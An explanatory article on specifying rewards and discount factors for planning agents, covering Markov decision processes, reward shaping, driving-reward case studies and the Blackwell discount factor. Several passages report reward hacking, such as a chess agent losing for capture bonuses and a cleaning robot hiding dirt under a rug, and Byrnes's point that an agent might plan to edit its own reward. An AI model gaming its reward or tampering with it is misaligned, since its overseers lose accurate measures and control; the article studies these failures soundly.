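# Reward shaping and time discounting when specifying rewards for planning agents

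## How a planning agent uses rewards and discounts

A planning agent is a program that chooses actions by predicting their consequences. It has a model that gives, for any situation and action, the situations likely to come next. The agent uses this model to work out possible courses of events, adds up a number called the reward along each one, and takes the first action of the course with the highest total. Usually it then repeats the calculation from the new situation. Chess programs and many robot controllers work in roughly this way. Somebody has to specify the reward, and because the agent has no other measure of success, those numbers determine which courses of events it prefers. Its preferences also depend on how much late rewards count, which is a choice designers can more easily overlook.

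### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), covers in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent is in some state, a description of the situation, and picks an action. Transition probabilities give the likelihood of each next state, given the present state and the action, and the agent receives a reward with each transition. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A trajectory is one possible sequence of states and actions from start to end, and a policy is a rule for which action to take in each state.

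The return is the total reward along a trajectory, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + γ³·r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, which counts in full. Suppose γ is 0.9, the next two actions earn nothing and the third earns 10. That reward comes two steps later than r₁, so it counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. Working backwards gives the same value, since the reward is worth 10 at the step that earns it, 9 one step earlier and 8.1 one step before that. Discounting also keeps the sums finite when a task has no end. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

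Since the world may be uncertain, the agent compares expected returns, which are averages over trajectories weighted by their probability. A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state onwards if the agent follows that policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state after it. This lets a planner compare expected returns without listing every trajectory.

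One of Sutton and Barto's examples is an office robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. On a high charge it can search for cans or wait for people to bring them, and on a low charge it can also go and recharge. Searching finds more cans but runs the battery down. If a search on a low charge empties the battery, the robot collects nothing and gets a reward of −3, and somebody has to rescue it before it starts again on a high charge.

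Sutton and Barto's chapter leaves the other quantities as symbols, so the figures here are only an illustration. Let a successful search bring in 2 cans on average and a wait 1, let half of all searches on a high charge leave the charge low, let half of those on a low charge end in a rescue, and let γ be 0.9. Take the policy "search when high, recharge when low". The Bellman equation gives V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [½V(high) + ½V(low)] and V(low) = 0.9 × V(high), so the two values are 13.79 and 12.41. The planner can then price each action on a low charge, assuming that it goes back to the policy afterwards:

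| Action on a low charge | Expected reward now | Discounted value of what follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 0 | 12.41 | 12.41 |
| Wait | 1 | 11.17 | 12.17 |
| Search | −0.5 | 11.79 | 11.29 |

Recharging wins, although it earns nothing on the step itself. (With γ at 0 only the immediate reward would count, and the robot would sit and wait for ever.)

### Ranking trajectories and gambles

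That calculation uses the reward only for comparison. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) states this formally. Given a reward and a discount, one trajectory ranks above another that starts from the same state exactly when its return is higher. A gamble (a probability distribution over trajectories) ranks by its expected return.

In one example, a car has three possible trajectories: it drives safely (return 10), stays parked (0) or crashes (−50). A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so a planner with this reward would take the gamble over staying parked. Knox uses the same numbers in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* and marks the result as a mismatch with what a human stakeholder would choose. The reward ranks the three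 certain outcomes correctly but leads the planner to accept too much risk.

If only the ranking of policies matters, many different rewards are equivalent. For example, doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives the exact condition for a fixed discount and fixed transition probabilities. Two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by positive scaling, by potential-based shaping (a way of adding reward that cancels out along the trajectory), or by moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing its expected reward.

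Adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior is best. Knox points out that it is safe if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, but typical tasks with a goal state do not meet this condition. For example, if a maze gives a reward of −1 per step, the quickest way out is best. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, so without discounting, the agent gains by never leaving.

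A reward function is an incomplete specification without its discount. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that a designer who changes the discount can adjust the reward to keep the same set of optimal policies. But this adjustment does not guarantee that the suboptimal policies stay in the same order.

Can every goal take this form? The reward hypothesis, due to Sutton, holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising expected total reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a goal would have to be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a preference between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility:

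- the preference must compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equal;
- it must not run in circles;
- it must survive mixing both sides with the same third gamble;
- between a better and a worse outcome there must be some probability at which a mixture of the two is exactly as good as a middling one.

The fifth condition is their own and concerns time. Adding the same first step before two futures must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor is the discount. Preferences that meet all five conditions correspond to a reward on single steps, unique up to scale, and a discount that may vary from step to step. The constant γ in the return formula is a special case of this discount.

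Some ordinary goals fail these conditions. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that must maximise one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a minimum. Gamble A meets the minimum and gamble B doesn't, so the agent prefers A. When each is mixed half and half with a third gamble that is well above the minimum, both mixtures meet it, and the agent prefers B's mixture because it earns more of the first reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that some environments have tasks that no reward on states and actions can express. One example is taking different actions in two states, where it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. A reward that depends on one step at a time cannot pick out exactly those two policies, though later work by Abel and colleagues solves this by adding information to the state. *Three Dogmas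 of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the more philosophical objection that a single number leaves no room for values that people consider incomparable or incommensurable. A designer who uses a single number anyway has decided how to trade those values off, perhaps without noticing.

### Task, proxy and shaping rewards

The word "reward" is used for three things that serve different purposes. The task reward expresses what the designer wants achieved. For chess, Sutton and Barto give the natural choice as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A shaping reward is extra reward that guides the agent towards the task without being part of it, such as a small bonus for each captured piece. The proxy reward is whatever the agent receives. It may be the task reward, the task reward plus shaping, or something cruder that the designer could measure and hoped would be adequate.

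A proxy reward causes problems when it ranks trajectories differently from the task reward. As another illustration, if the chess agent gets an extra half point per capture, with no discounting, a win with three captures returns 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, while a loss with nine captures returns −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, so a competent planner will choose the loss. Gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers the task return is called reward hacking. In their chapter, Sutton and Barto warn against this kind of bonus and advise designers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved, and to put knowledge about how to achieve it elsewhere, such as in the initial policy.

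Knox recommends writing an aligned task reward first, then a separate shaping reward, if any. He observes that most reinforcement learning problems come with a single reward function that already includes shaping. This makes the chess mistake hard to spot, because nobody has a return based on the task reward alone to check the agent against.

### Maximising a reward and being trained by one

The planner described so far computes its plans directly from the written reward. It may use value iteration, which keeps a table of value estimates and updates each state's estimate from those of neighbouring states until the estimates stop changing. Or it may search a tree of possible actions and compare their returns. Either way, editing the reward changes the next plan without further training.

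In much of reinforcement learning, by contrast, a learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust a neural network, so that the kind of action that led to reward becomes more likely in similar situations. The trained network need not refer to the reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in the can. Training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do this, and these may well concern trash rather than the button. Similarly, if the goal in training is also the only red object around, selecting for reward selects just as much for reaching red objects.

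In a 2023 note, Turner limited the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning in a model. He also grants that AIXI, an uncomputable theoretical agent, explicitly maximises reward. One commenter agreed that trained policies probably do not purely optimise anything, but doubted the particular departures Turner describes, noting that deep reinforcement learning typically looks for policies that achieve a lot of reward. That seems a fair objection to the stronger reading of the essay, but the red-object case remains ambiguous because both policies achieve the same reward.

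The ambiguity shows up when the environment changes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early experimental study, defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little of the reward it was trained on and appears to optimise a different one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place when situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare. A policy that pursues the wrong goal then already earns close to the best average return, so there is little pressure to correct it.

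A planning agent can have the same problem if it judges its plans by something it has learned. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes such an agent in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021). It has a learned world-model that makes predictions, a planner that proposes plans, a learned value function that judges how good those plans are, and a reward calculator written by the programmers. The reward calculator runs only after the agent has carried out a plan, and its signal then updates the value function.

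This learned value function is an estimate, unlike the exact one in the Bellman equation. It estimates the total reward still to come, so it should differ from the reward of a single step. Byrnes claims that it will also differ from that total, and he gives several reasons. The reward calculator and the value function take different inputs. The reward calculator might read a button or a camera, while the value function works on concepts in the world-model, including ideas that the reward calculator has no way to evaluate. The history of rewards is also ambiguous, because a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying may have produced the same record. Finally, the learning algorithm can attribute a reward to the wrong cause.

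The clearest example in *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) is human. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug that they have never tried. On Byrnes's account, the brain's reward function would score taking the drug as good, but the learned value function scores the plan as bad, and people use the value function to decide whether to act. Some people go further and take a medicine that blunts the reward itself. This is sensible for the person, but it is a worrying precedent for a programmer who wrote a reward function and expected it to govern behaviour. The reward function updates the value function only after the agent acts, which is too late if the agent's plan was to edit the reward.

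Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in a paper on alignment and deep learning, consider a planner with a learned transition model and a learned reward model. If the reward model is systematically biased, improving the transition model can make the agent's behavior worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently.

All this limits what a designer can learn from theorems about optimal policies. Such theorems identify the best behaviour under a given reward, or the changes to a reward that leave the best behaviour unchanged. They apply strictly to an agent that maximises the written reward exactly, in an accurate model, and need more care when applied to a trained policy or a learned value function. In a comment under the 2025 post, Byrnes notes that most reinforcement learning algorithms reach reward-maximising behaviour given infinite time in a finite, fully explored environment,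 but that no general guarantee holds outside those conditions. Turner adds that no real agent will explore like that, since one that tried every action would soon destroy itself. An agent may also learn different things during training from two rewards with the same optimal policy, and Abel and colleagues leave the effect of reward on learning to future work.

Many real systems combine search with learning. As a comment under the post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* points out, programs in the style of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player, search for reward directly but start from learned heuristics that guide the search. When such a program stops searching before the end of the game and uses a learned value to estimate the rest, the written reward applies only to the steps it has searched.

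## Writing the task reward and testing which trajectories it prefers

When a planner computes its plans directly from the written reward, a designer can predict many of its choices by hand. The designer writes down a few trajectories, calculates their returns, and checks whether the better trajectories have the higher returns. This can expose serious errors before the planner runs.

### From outcomes to a reward per step

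Knox says that there are no established best practices for writing a task reward, and only sketches a procedure. The designer picks the simplest set of outcome variables that separates success from failure and one degree of success from another. For each variable, the designer finds a per-step quantity that adds up to the variable's value over the trajectory. The designer then combines these quantities in a weighted sum and adjusts the weights until the resulting ranking of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, matches their own.

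In a maze, the outcome variable is the time taken to get out. With a reward of −1 per step, a return of −14 means the agent took fourteen steps. In a game without draws, a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise makes the expected return equal to the probability of winning. Knox recommends returns that people can interpret this way because they show what the task is.

He contrasts this with two other rewards for the same maze. One gives +1 for each move towards the exit and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, its return is the number of moves towards the exit, so the agent can keep increasing it by stepping back and forth forever. The other gives 0 for a move towards the exit and −1 for any other move. The agent then takes the shortest route, but only while the designer's list of good moves is correct. If somebody moves the exit, the agent still gets a higher reward for walking towards the old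 one.

Both of these rewards are for following a method. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding what one wants achieved, and Knox condenses this into the rule that designers should specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses fuel to explain the difference. People want both low fuel costs and few collisions, so if a planner trades one against the other using the right weights, people are better off overall. But nobody values being in the exact centre of a lane for its own sake, so a planner rewarded for this may sacrifice things people do want.

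Even a genuine outcome can be hard to score step by step. For progress towards a destination, the obvious reward is the fraction of the route covered in each step, which adds up to 1 over a complete trip. Under this reward, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting out. Knox and colleagues prefer the service that cancels. They suggest scoring the passenger's benefit from being left at a given place, which is probably lowest far from both ends of the route. That benefit also depends on things the car may not know, such as whether the passenger is going to the drug store for urgent medicine or a snack.

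Weights are also hard to choose because comfort, delay and injury are measured in different units. Knox and colleagues propose converting everything to money where possible. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip is worth $20, a planner using that valuation breaks even at one death per 580,000 completed trips. Someone still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable, but the conversion makes it explicit enough to debate. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), work on automated driving still gives this design stage too little attention.

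### Comparing two trajectories

If everyone agrees that one trajectory is better than another, the better one should have the higher return. Suppose a car earns +1 for progress on each of four steps and then gets −1 for crashing, for a return of 3. A car that stays parked gets 0, so a planner choosing between the two drives off and crashes. A designer who checked only individual steps would miss the problem, because progress earns a positive reward and crashing a negative one.

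Knox and colleagues applied this test to published work. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 in detail, usually after writing to the authors for missing information. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the returns of a drive that goes well until a crash halfway and of a car that never moves. The crash had the higher return in seven. One of these rewards, from the paper introducing the driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the halfway crash returns 501 and the parked car 0. The parked car would have the higher return only if the deduction exceeded 501.

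These figures are estimates that depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. But the crash scores higher by more than 500 points in every case, so moderate changes to the assumed speed or route length would not reverse the ranking. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where crashing matters less.

In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward also included shaping. Some rewarded the car for overtaking or for keeping its distance from other vehicles, and others penalised it for changing lanes. That penalty also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of these 13 papers, eight were studied in detail, and none of them separated the shaping from the task reward or used a form of shaping known to leave the best policy unchanged. Only one of the eight discussed a drawback,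 reporting that its racing cars missed the best line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

The same comparison helps when an agent's behaviour looks odd. Knox and colleagues suggest taking the observed trajectory, changing it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and calculating the return of each version. If the original scores higher, the reward probably contains a loophole.

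A designer can also write the bad behaviour by hand and score it before training anything. The preprint *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) does this for a robot on a small grid with four patches of dirt, each of which it can carry to a bin or cover with a rug. The proxy reward counts cells that look clean to a sensor. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covers dirt scored 24.0 on this proxy and delivered no patches to the bin, while one that carries dirt to the bin scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 patches on average. Even a near tie is a failure, because it gives a planner no reason to do the extra work of visiting the bin. Osei then trained a network on the proxy, and it learned to cover dirt and delivered nothing. One agent on one layout is little evidence of how often this happens, but the hand-written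 policies had shown the fault in advance.

### Comparing a certainty with a gamble

In the earlier example, with returns of 10 for success, 0 for idling and −50 for a crash, a 90% chance of success was enough for the planner to set off. The break-even probability p, which Knox and colleagues call the indifference point, comes from setting the gamble equal to the sure thing:

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 50/60 = 5/6.

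The planner drives whenever success is more likely than 5/6, which means that it accepts almost one crash in every six trips. Hardly anyone would get into that car. In general,

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)],

where G is the return.

A designer can also work backwards from an acceptable risk. If success is worth 10, idling is worth 0, and the highest acceptable risk is one crash in 100,000 trips, a crash has to score about −1,000,000. Some learning algorithms clip rewards to a fixed range, which can make a crash count no more than a minor event.

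Two of the nine driving rewards give the parked car a higher return than the crash, and Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference point for both. One, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections, gives −0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds, +1 for getting across and −10 for a collision. A successful crossing takes about 20 steps and returns 0.8. Waiting until the 20-second limit takes 100 steps and returns −1, and a crash after 10 steps returns −10.1. The planner is therefore indifferent between crossing and waiting when the probability of a successful crossing is 9.1/10.9, or 0.835, so it again accepts about one crash in six attempts.

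To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted indifference points into kilometres driven per collision. The indifference point is 0.11 km for the intersection reward and about 1 km for the most cautious of the nine rewards. Even that reward would rate as acceptable a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The comparison is rough, since an intersection is more dangerous than an average stretch of road and the human figures cover only collisions reported to the police, but a factor of 2,000 is large enough to allow for considerable error.

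The time limit affects the result too. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds when the view was blocked. If the other figures stay the same, the total penalty for idling rises from 1 to 3, and the indifference point falls to 0.65 by the same formula. The planner now accepts roughly one crash in three, even though the reward function is unchanged. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward, discount, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

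A heavy crash penalty can stop a learning agent from ever driving, because the agent crashes often early in training and correctly concludes that driving is not worth it. Knox and colleagues say the designer can start with a better policy, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. This is less of a problem for a planner with an accurate model, which can find a safe route without crashing first.

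### Rescaling and adding constants

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant preserves the ranking of trajectories and every indifference point. Adding a constant may change both when trajectories differ in length, as the intersection reward shows. The first row below uses the estimates of Knox and colleagues, and the other rows are calculated from it.

| Change to the reward | Success (20 steps) | Idle (100 steps) | Crash (10 steps) | Highest return |
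|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | Success |
| Multiply by 10 | 8 | −10 | −101 | Success |
| Add 0.03 per step | 1.4 | 2 | −9.8 | Idle |
| Subtract 0.11 per step | −1.4 | −12 | −11.2 | Success |
| Subtract 1.2 per step | −23.2 | −121 | −22.1 | Crash |

A small bonus per step makes the car stall, because waiting lasts longest. A large penalty per step makes crashing the best choice, because it ends the episode soonest. The problem is harder to notice when the penalty is 0.11 per step, because success still ranks first and the reward looks fine in ordinary conditions. But crashing now ranks above idling, so if something blocks the way across, the planner's best remaining option is to crash.

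Adding a constant to the reward at each step can change the agent's attitude to risk even if it doesn't change how trajectories are ranked. For example, adding 0.01 per step cancels the time penalty and gives returns of 1, 0 and −10. The ranking stays the same, but the indifference point rises from 0.835 to 10/11, or about 0.909.

### How experts design rewards in practice

Few designers seem to do these calculations. For eight of the driving papers, the researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed the reward. All eight rewards came from trial and error, which meant training an agent, looking at its behaviour, adjusting the reward and repeating. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

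The researchers then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward in a one-hour session. The task used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and thirst returned with a 10% chance per step. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct answer was to give 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise.

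Booth and colleagues tested the submitted rewards with value iteration, so poor learning cannot explain the failures. They checked whether the resulting policy kept the agent fed for as long as the policy computed from the correct reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submissions passed. With food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 did, so 53% of the participants had failed to specify the task. (The test used each participant's own discount, so a poor choice there could also have caused a failure.)

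Most participants (83%) had scored states by how good they seemed. One gave 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable by itself. For a rough comparison, suppose food and water are nine steps apart and the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way, about 10 during some ten steps of eating, and −9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The total is about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Staying at the water earns 0.3 for every step on which the agent isn't thirsty.

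Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. Changing the discount or the learning rate produced a ranking almost unrelated to the old one, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 would mean the same order). In the study with people, 15 of 22 participants had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is loose because a participant counted even if the final choice did better under the other two. These results concern learning more than planning, and all of them come from one toy task. The failures under value iteration are more worrying for anyone writing a reward for a planner.

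Knox and colleagues see two legitimate uses for trial and error: tuning a separate shaping reward, and learning from an agent's behaviour that the task reward left out something people care about. Changing the task reward merely because the agent performs badly is a mistake, because that reward defines the problem the agent is meant to solve.

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared goals and rewards as ways for people without AI expertise to specify tasks. The participants were equally capable of specifying and interpreting both, but they strongly preferred goals.

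### Preferences that no single reward can express

All this tuning assumes that some reward matches the designer's preferences, which is true only if those preferences meet the five conditions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. One of these, continuity, guarantees that an indifference point exists, and a common attitude to safety violates it. Suppose someone prefers a successful drive to staying parked, but refuses any gamble with a chance of a crash, however small. If success is worth 10, idling 0 and a crash −X, the planner breaks even when the probability of success is p = X/(10 + X). This is below 1 for every finite X, so the planner always accepts some risk. A penalty of a million still allows a risk of about one crash in 100,000 trips. An infinite penalty doesn't help, because in the real world even a parked car has some chance of being in a crash. Every option would score minus infinity,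 and the planner could not rank them. The designer has to name an acceptable risk or enforce the prohibition outside the reward.

Preferences that meet the first four conditions but not the fifth, the one about time, can still be written as a reward. The reward at each step is the change in the value of the history so far, so calculating it may require the entire history. For example, if a passenger minds the third detour much more than the first, a reward on single steps works only if the state includes a count of detours. Adding together objectives with different discounts also generally violates the fifth condition.

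The inexpressible task described earlier, from Abel and colleagues, was a set of acceptable policies. They also consider tasks that partially rank policies or trajectories, and rewards on single steps can express many of these but not all. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes other formalisms, including linear temporal logic, which specifies what must always or eventually happen, and multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps several rewards separate. These formalisms also differ in which tasks they can express, so a designer who replaces a single reward with one of them still has to check that it can express the task.

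## Choosing how future rewards are discounted

The driving calculations in the previous section left out discounting, so a crash counted the same whether it came after a second or after an hour. With a discount factor γ below 1, the timing matters, and two planners with the same reward but different discount factors can behave differently.

### How γ changes the preferred trajectory

Suppose a planner with discount factor γ can get a reward of 1 after 10 steps or a reward of 2 after 60 steps. It prefers the larger reward if 2γ⁶⁰ > γ¹⁰, which means γ⁵⁰ > ½, or γ above about 0.986. At γ = 0.99, the larger reward is worth 1.09 and the smaller one 0.90, so the planner waits. At γ = 0.98, the larger reward is worth 0.60 and the smaller one 0.82, so it takes the smaller reward.

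If the larger reward comes D steps after the smaller one, the agent prefers the larger reward when γ is above (smaller/larger)^(1/D). *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) derives the same expression for an agent with a small, distracting reward nearby and a large one further off. If the larger reward is twice the smaller, γ must be above 0.993 for a gap of 100 steps and above 0.9993 for a gap of 1,000.

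Discounting shrinks penalties in the same way. An action that gives a reward of 1 now and a penalty of 10 after n steps has a discounted value of 1 − 10γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, this is positive when the penalty is 230 or more steps away, so the planner takes the action even though its undiscounted rewards sum to −9. Making the penalty ten times larger extends this threshold by only about 229 steps. Even a penalty of a million, which limited the car to one crash in 100,000 trips in the previous section, counts for less than an immediate reward of 1 if it comes 1,375 steps later.

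Discounting generally makes a planner hurry gains and postpone penalties, and the planner will give up some reward to do either. Suppose a penalty of 10 is due now, but the planner can postpone it for 100 steps by taking a penalty of 6 instead, as often as it likes. With γ = 0.99, taking a penalty of 6 every 100 steps forever adds up to a discounted penalty of 9.46. That is less than 10, so the planner keeps postponing the larger penalty, and by the second postponement its undiscounted penalties already total 12.

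Discounting can also make a planner more cautious. With the intersection reward from the previous section, a crash comes after 10 steps and a successful crossing only after 20, so discounting shrinks the reward for crossing by a larger factor than the penalty for crashing. It also reduces the penalty for a long wait. Repeating the calculation with γ = 0.99 raises the indifference point from 0.835 to 0.871, and γ = 0.9 raises it to 0.963. The car becomes more cautious only because of the order of events at this intersection.

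### From γ to clock time

A number like 0.99 is hard to judge by itself. Knox suggests calculating how long it takes for a reward to shrink to 10% of its value, which is log(0.1)/log(γ) steps. Another common measure is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps, at which a reward keeps a little over a third of its value. With steps of 0.1 seconds, as is common in automated driving, these are the times:

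| γ | Effective horizon | 10% of value left | 1% of value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 s | 2.2 s | 4.4 s |
| 0.99 | 10 s | 23 s | 46 s |
| 0.999 | 100 s | 230 s | 460 s |

At γ = 0.99, a collision one minute ahead counts for about 0.2% of its penalty. Even a million-point crash penalty counts for less than an immediate reward of 1 when the crash is more than two and a quarter minutes ahead.

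The table also shows that the effect of γ depends on the length of a step. If an engineer halves the step to 0.05 seconds and leaves γ at 0.99, all the times in that row halve, and the car gives less weight to later rewards even though the rewards haven't changed. To keep the old behaviour, the engineer would need to replace γ with its square root, about 0.995, and halve the per-step rewards to match the shorter step.

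### Why designers discount anyway

One reason to discount future rewards is to keep their sum finite in a task without an end. Another is that the task may stop unexpectedly. If it has a 1% chance of ending at each step, a reward n steps away arrives with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted total with γ = 0.99.

This second reason has limits. If the planner's model already includes the chance that the task will end, discounting for that chance counts it twice. The reason also applies only to rewards that stop when the task stops. If a robot damages a bridge and the bridge collapses a year later, the collapse harms people just as much whether or not the robot is still running.

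The third reason is that a lower γ makes learning and computation easier. In a small example from Knox, an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops, each two steps long. The left loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. From the starting state, one pass is worth 1 on the left and 2γ on the right, so the right loop is better when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.99, going right forever is worth 99.5, and going left once lowers this by 0.98, or about 1%. At γ = 0.999, the same mistake lowers the value by only 0.1%. An agent that estimates these values from experience needs far more accurate estimates at the higher γ, even though the right loop is better by a wide margin. Distant rewards also make the estimates noisier. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) write in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that moving γ close to 1 can cause severe instability in training and slow convergence.

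Knox therefore separates two discounts that many papers treat as one. The task discount is part of the problem and determines how to score a policy. The algorithm discount is a setting of the learning or planning method and should be no higher than the task discount. In the deep reinforcement learning papers Knox had seen, it was never above 0.999 and usually no more than 0.99. A designer may lower the algorithm discount to suit a weak planner or an inaccurate model, or as a safeguard against a wrong reward, but should still score the policy with the task discount. If the return rises under the algorithm discount but falls under the task discount, the algorithm is solving a different problem from the intended one.

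### Leaving the discount out

Knox recommends setting the task discount to 1 for tasks that end. He argues that people do not evaluate outcomes exponentially and that discounting makes the return harder to read. At γ = 0.99, for example, a fourteen-step walk through the maze scores −13.1 instead of −14.

Discounting can also make the planner choose a route that takes more steps on average, which is a worse problem than legibility. The discounted score for the maze cannot fall below −100, so a very long walk scores hardly worse than a long one. Suppose one route takes 150 steps for certain, and another takes either 10 or 1,000 steps with equal probability. The certain route scores −77.9 and the uncertain one −54.8, so the planner chooses the uncertain route, although it takes 505 steps on average. Without discounting, the planner would choose the certain route.

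For continuing tasks, which have no natural end, a designer can use the average reward per step over the long run. In Knox's example, the left loop averages 0.5 and the right loop 1, so the right loop is better and the designer doesn't have to choose a γ. But this average doesn't reflect anything that happens in a finite time, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. A warehouse robot that wrecks a million dollars' worth of stock in its first hour and then works normally has the same average as one that wrecked nothing. Average reward is also awkward to compute with, because a tiny change in the policy can make it jump and most recent algorithms rely on assumptions about the environment, some of which are NP-hard to check.

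### The Blackwell discount factor

The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that, in a task with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Raising γ beyond some point therefore no longer changes which policy is best. Such a policy also has the best possible average reward, and choosing it this way takes early losses into account, which comparing averages alone does not.

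There has to be a threshold because the value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it crosses zero only finitely many times unless it is zero everywhere. Since there are finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, there is a last crossing, and beyond it their ranking doesn't change. As *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes, this splits the range of γ into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

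Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every optimal policy is also optimal for all higher discounts. They stress that this is a stronger condition than the one in Blackwell's theorem, and they give an example with three actions:

- action A pays 1 at once;
- action B pays 6 after one step and −8 after two;
- action C pays 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two.

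Below γ = ¼, A is best because later rewards and penalties count for very little. Between ¼ and ½, B is best because the gain of 6 now counts for more, while the penalty of 8 is still heavily discounted. Above ½, A is best again, but C ties with it at exactly ¾. A planner using that value might therefore choose C, which is not optimal for any higher γ. The Blackwell discount factor here is ¾, even though A is optimal for every γ from ½ up.

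They also prove that the best policy can switch back and forth any number of times, at any chosen values of γ, even with only two policies. So if a designer tries 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 and gets the same plan each time, the result is encouraging but doesn't prove the plan would stay the same at 0.999.

Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper bound on the threshold that depends on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the probabilities and rewards. For Knox's two loops, which have three states, the bound is 1 − 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, while the true threshold is 0.5. At ten steps per second, a discount factor equal to the bound would give an effective horizon of over two billion years.

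Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, tighten such bounds considerably, and their results also cover two-player games. But they cite problems with random transitions and n states that do require an effective horizon on the order of 2^(n/3) steps, so adding three states doubles it. The computation needed to solve a discounted problem typically grows with that horizon.

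A designer who only wants the best average reward can use a shorter effective horizon. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a result by Zwick and Paterson that 8Wn³ steps are enough when nothing is random, where W is the largest reward. For the two loops, this gives 432 steps, or a γ of about 0.998, which a computer can handle easily.

### The argument against discounting in continuing tasks

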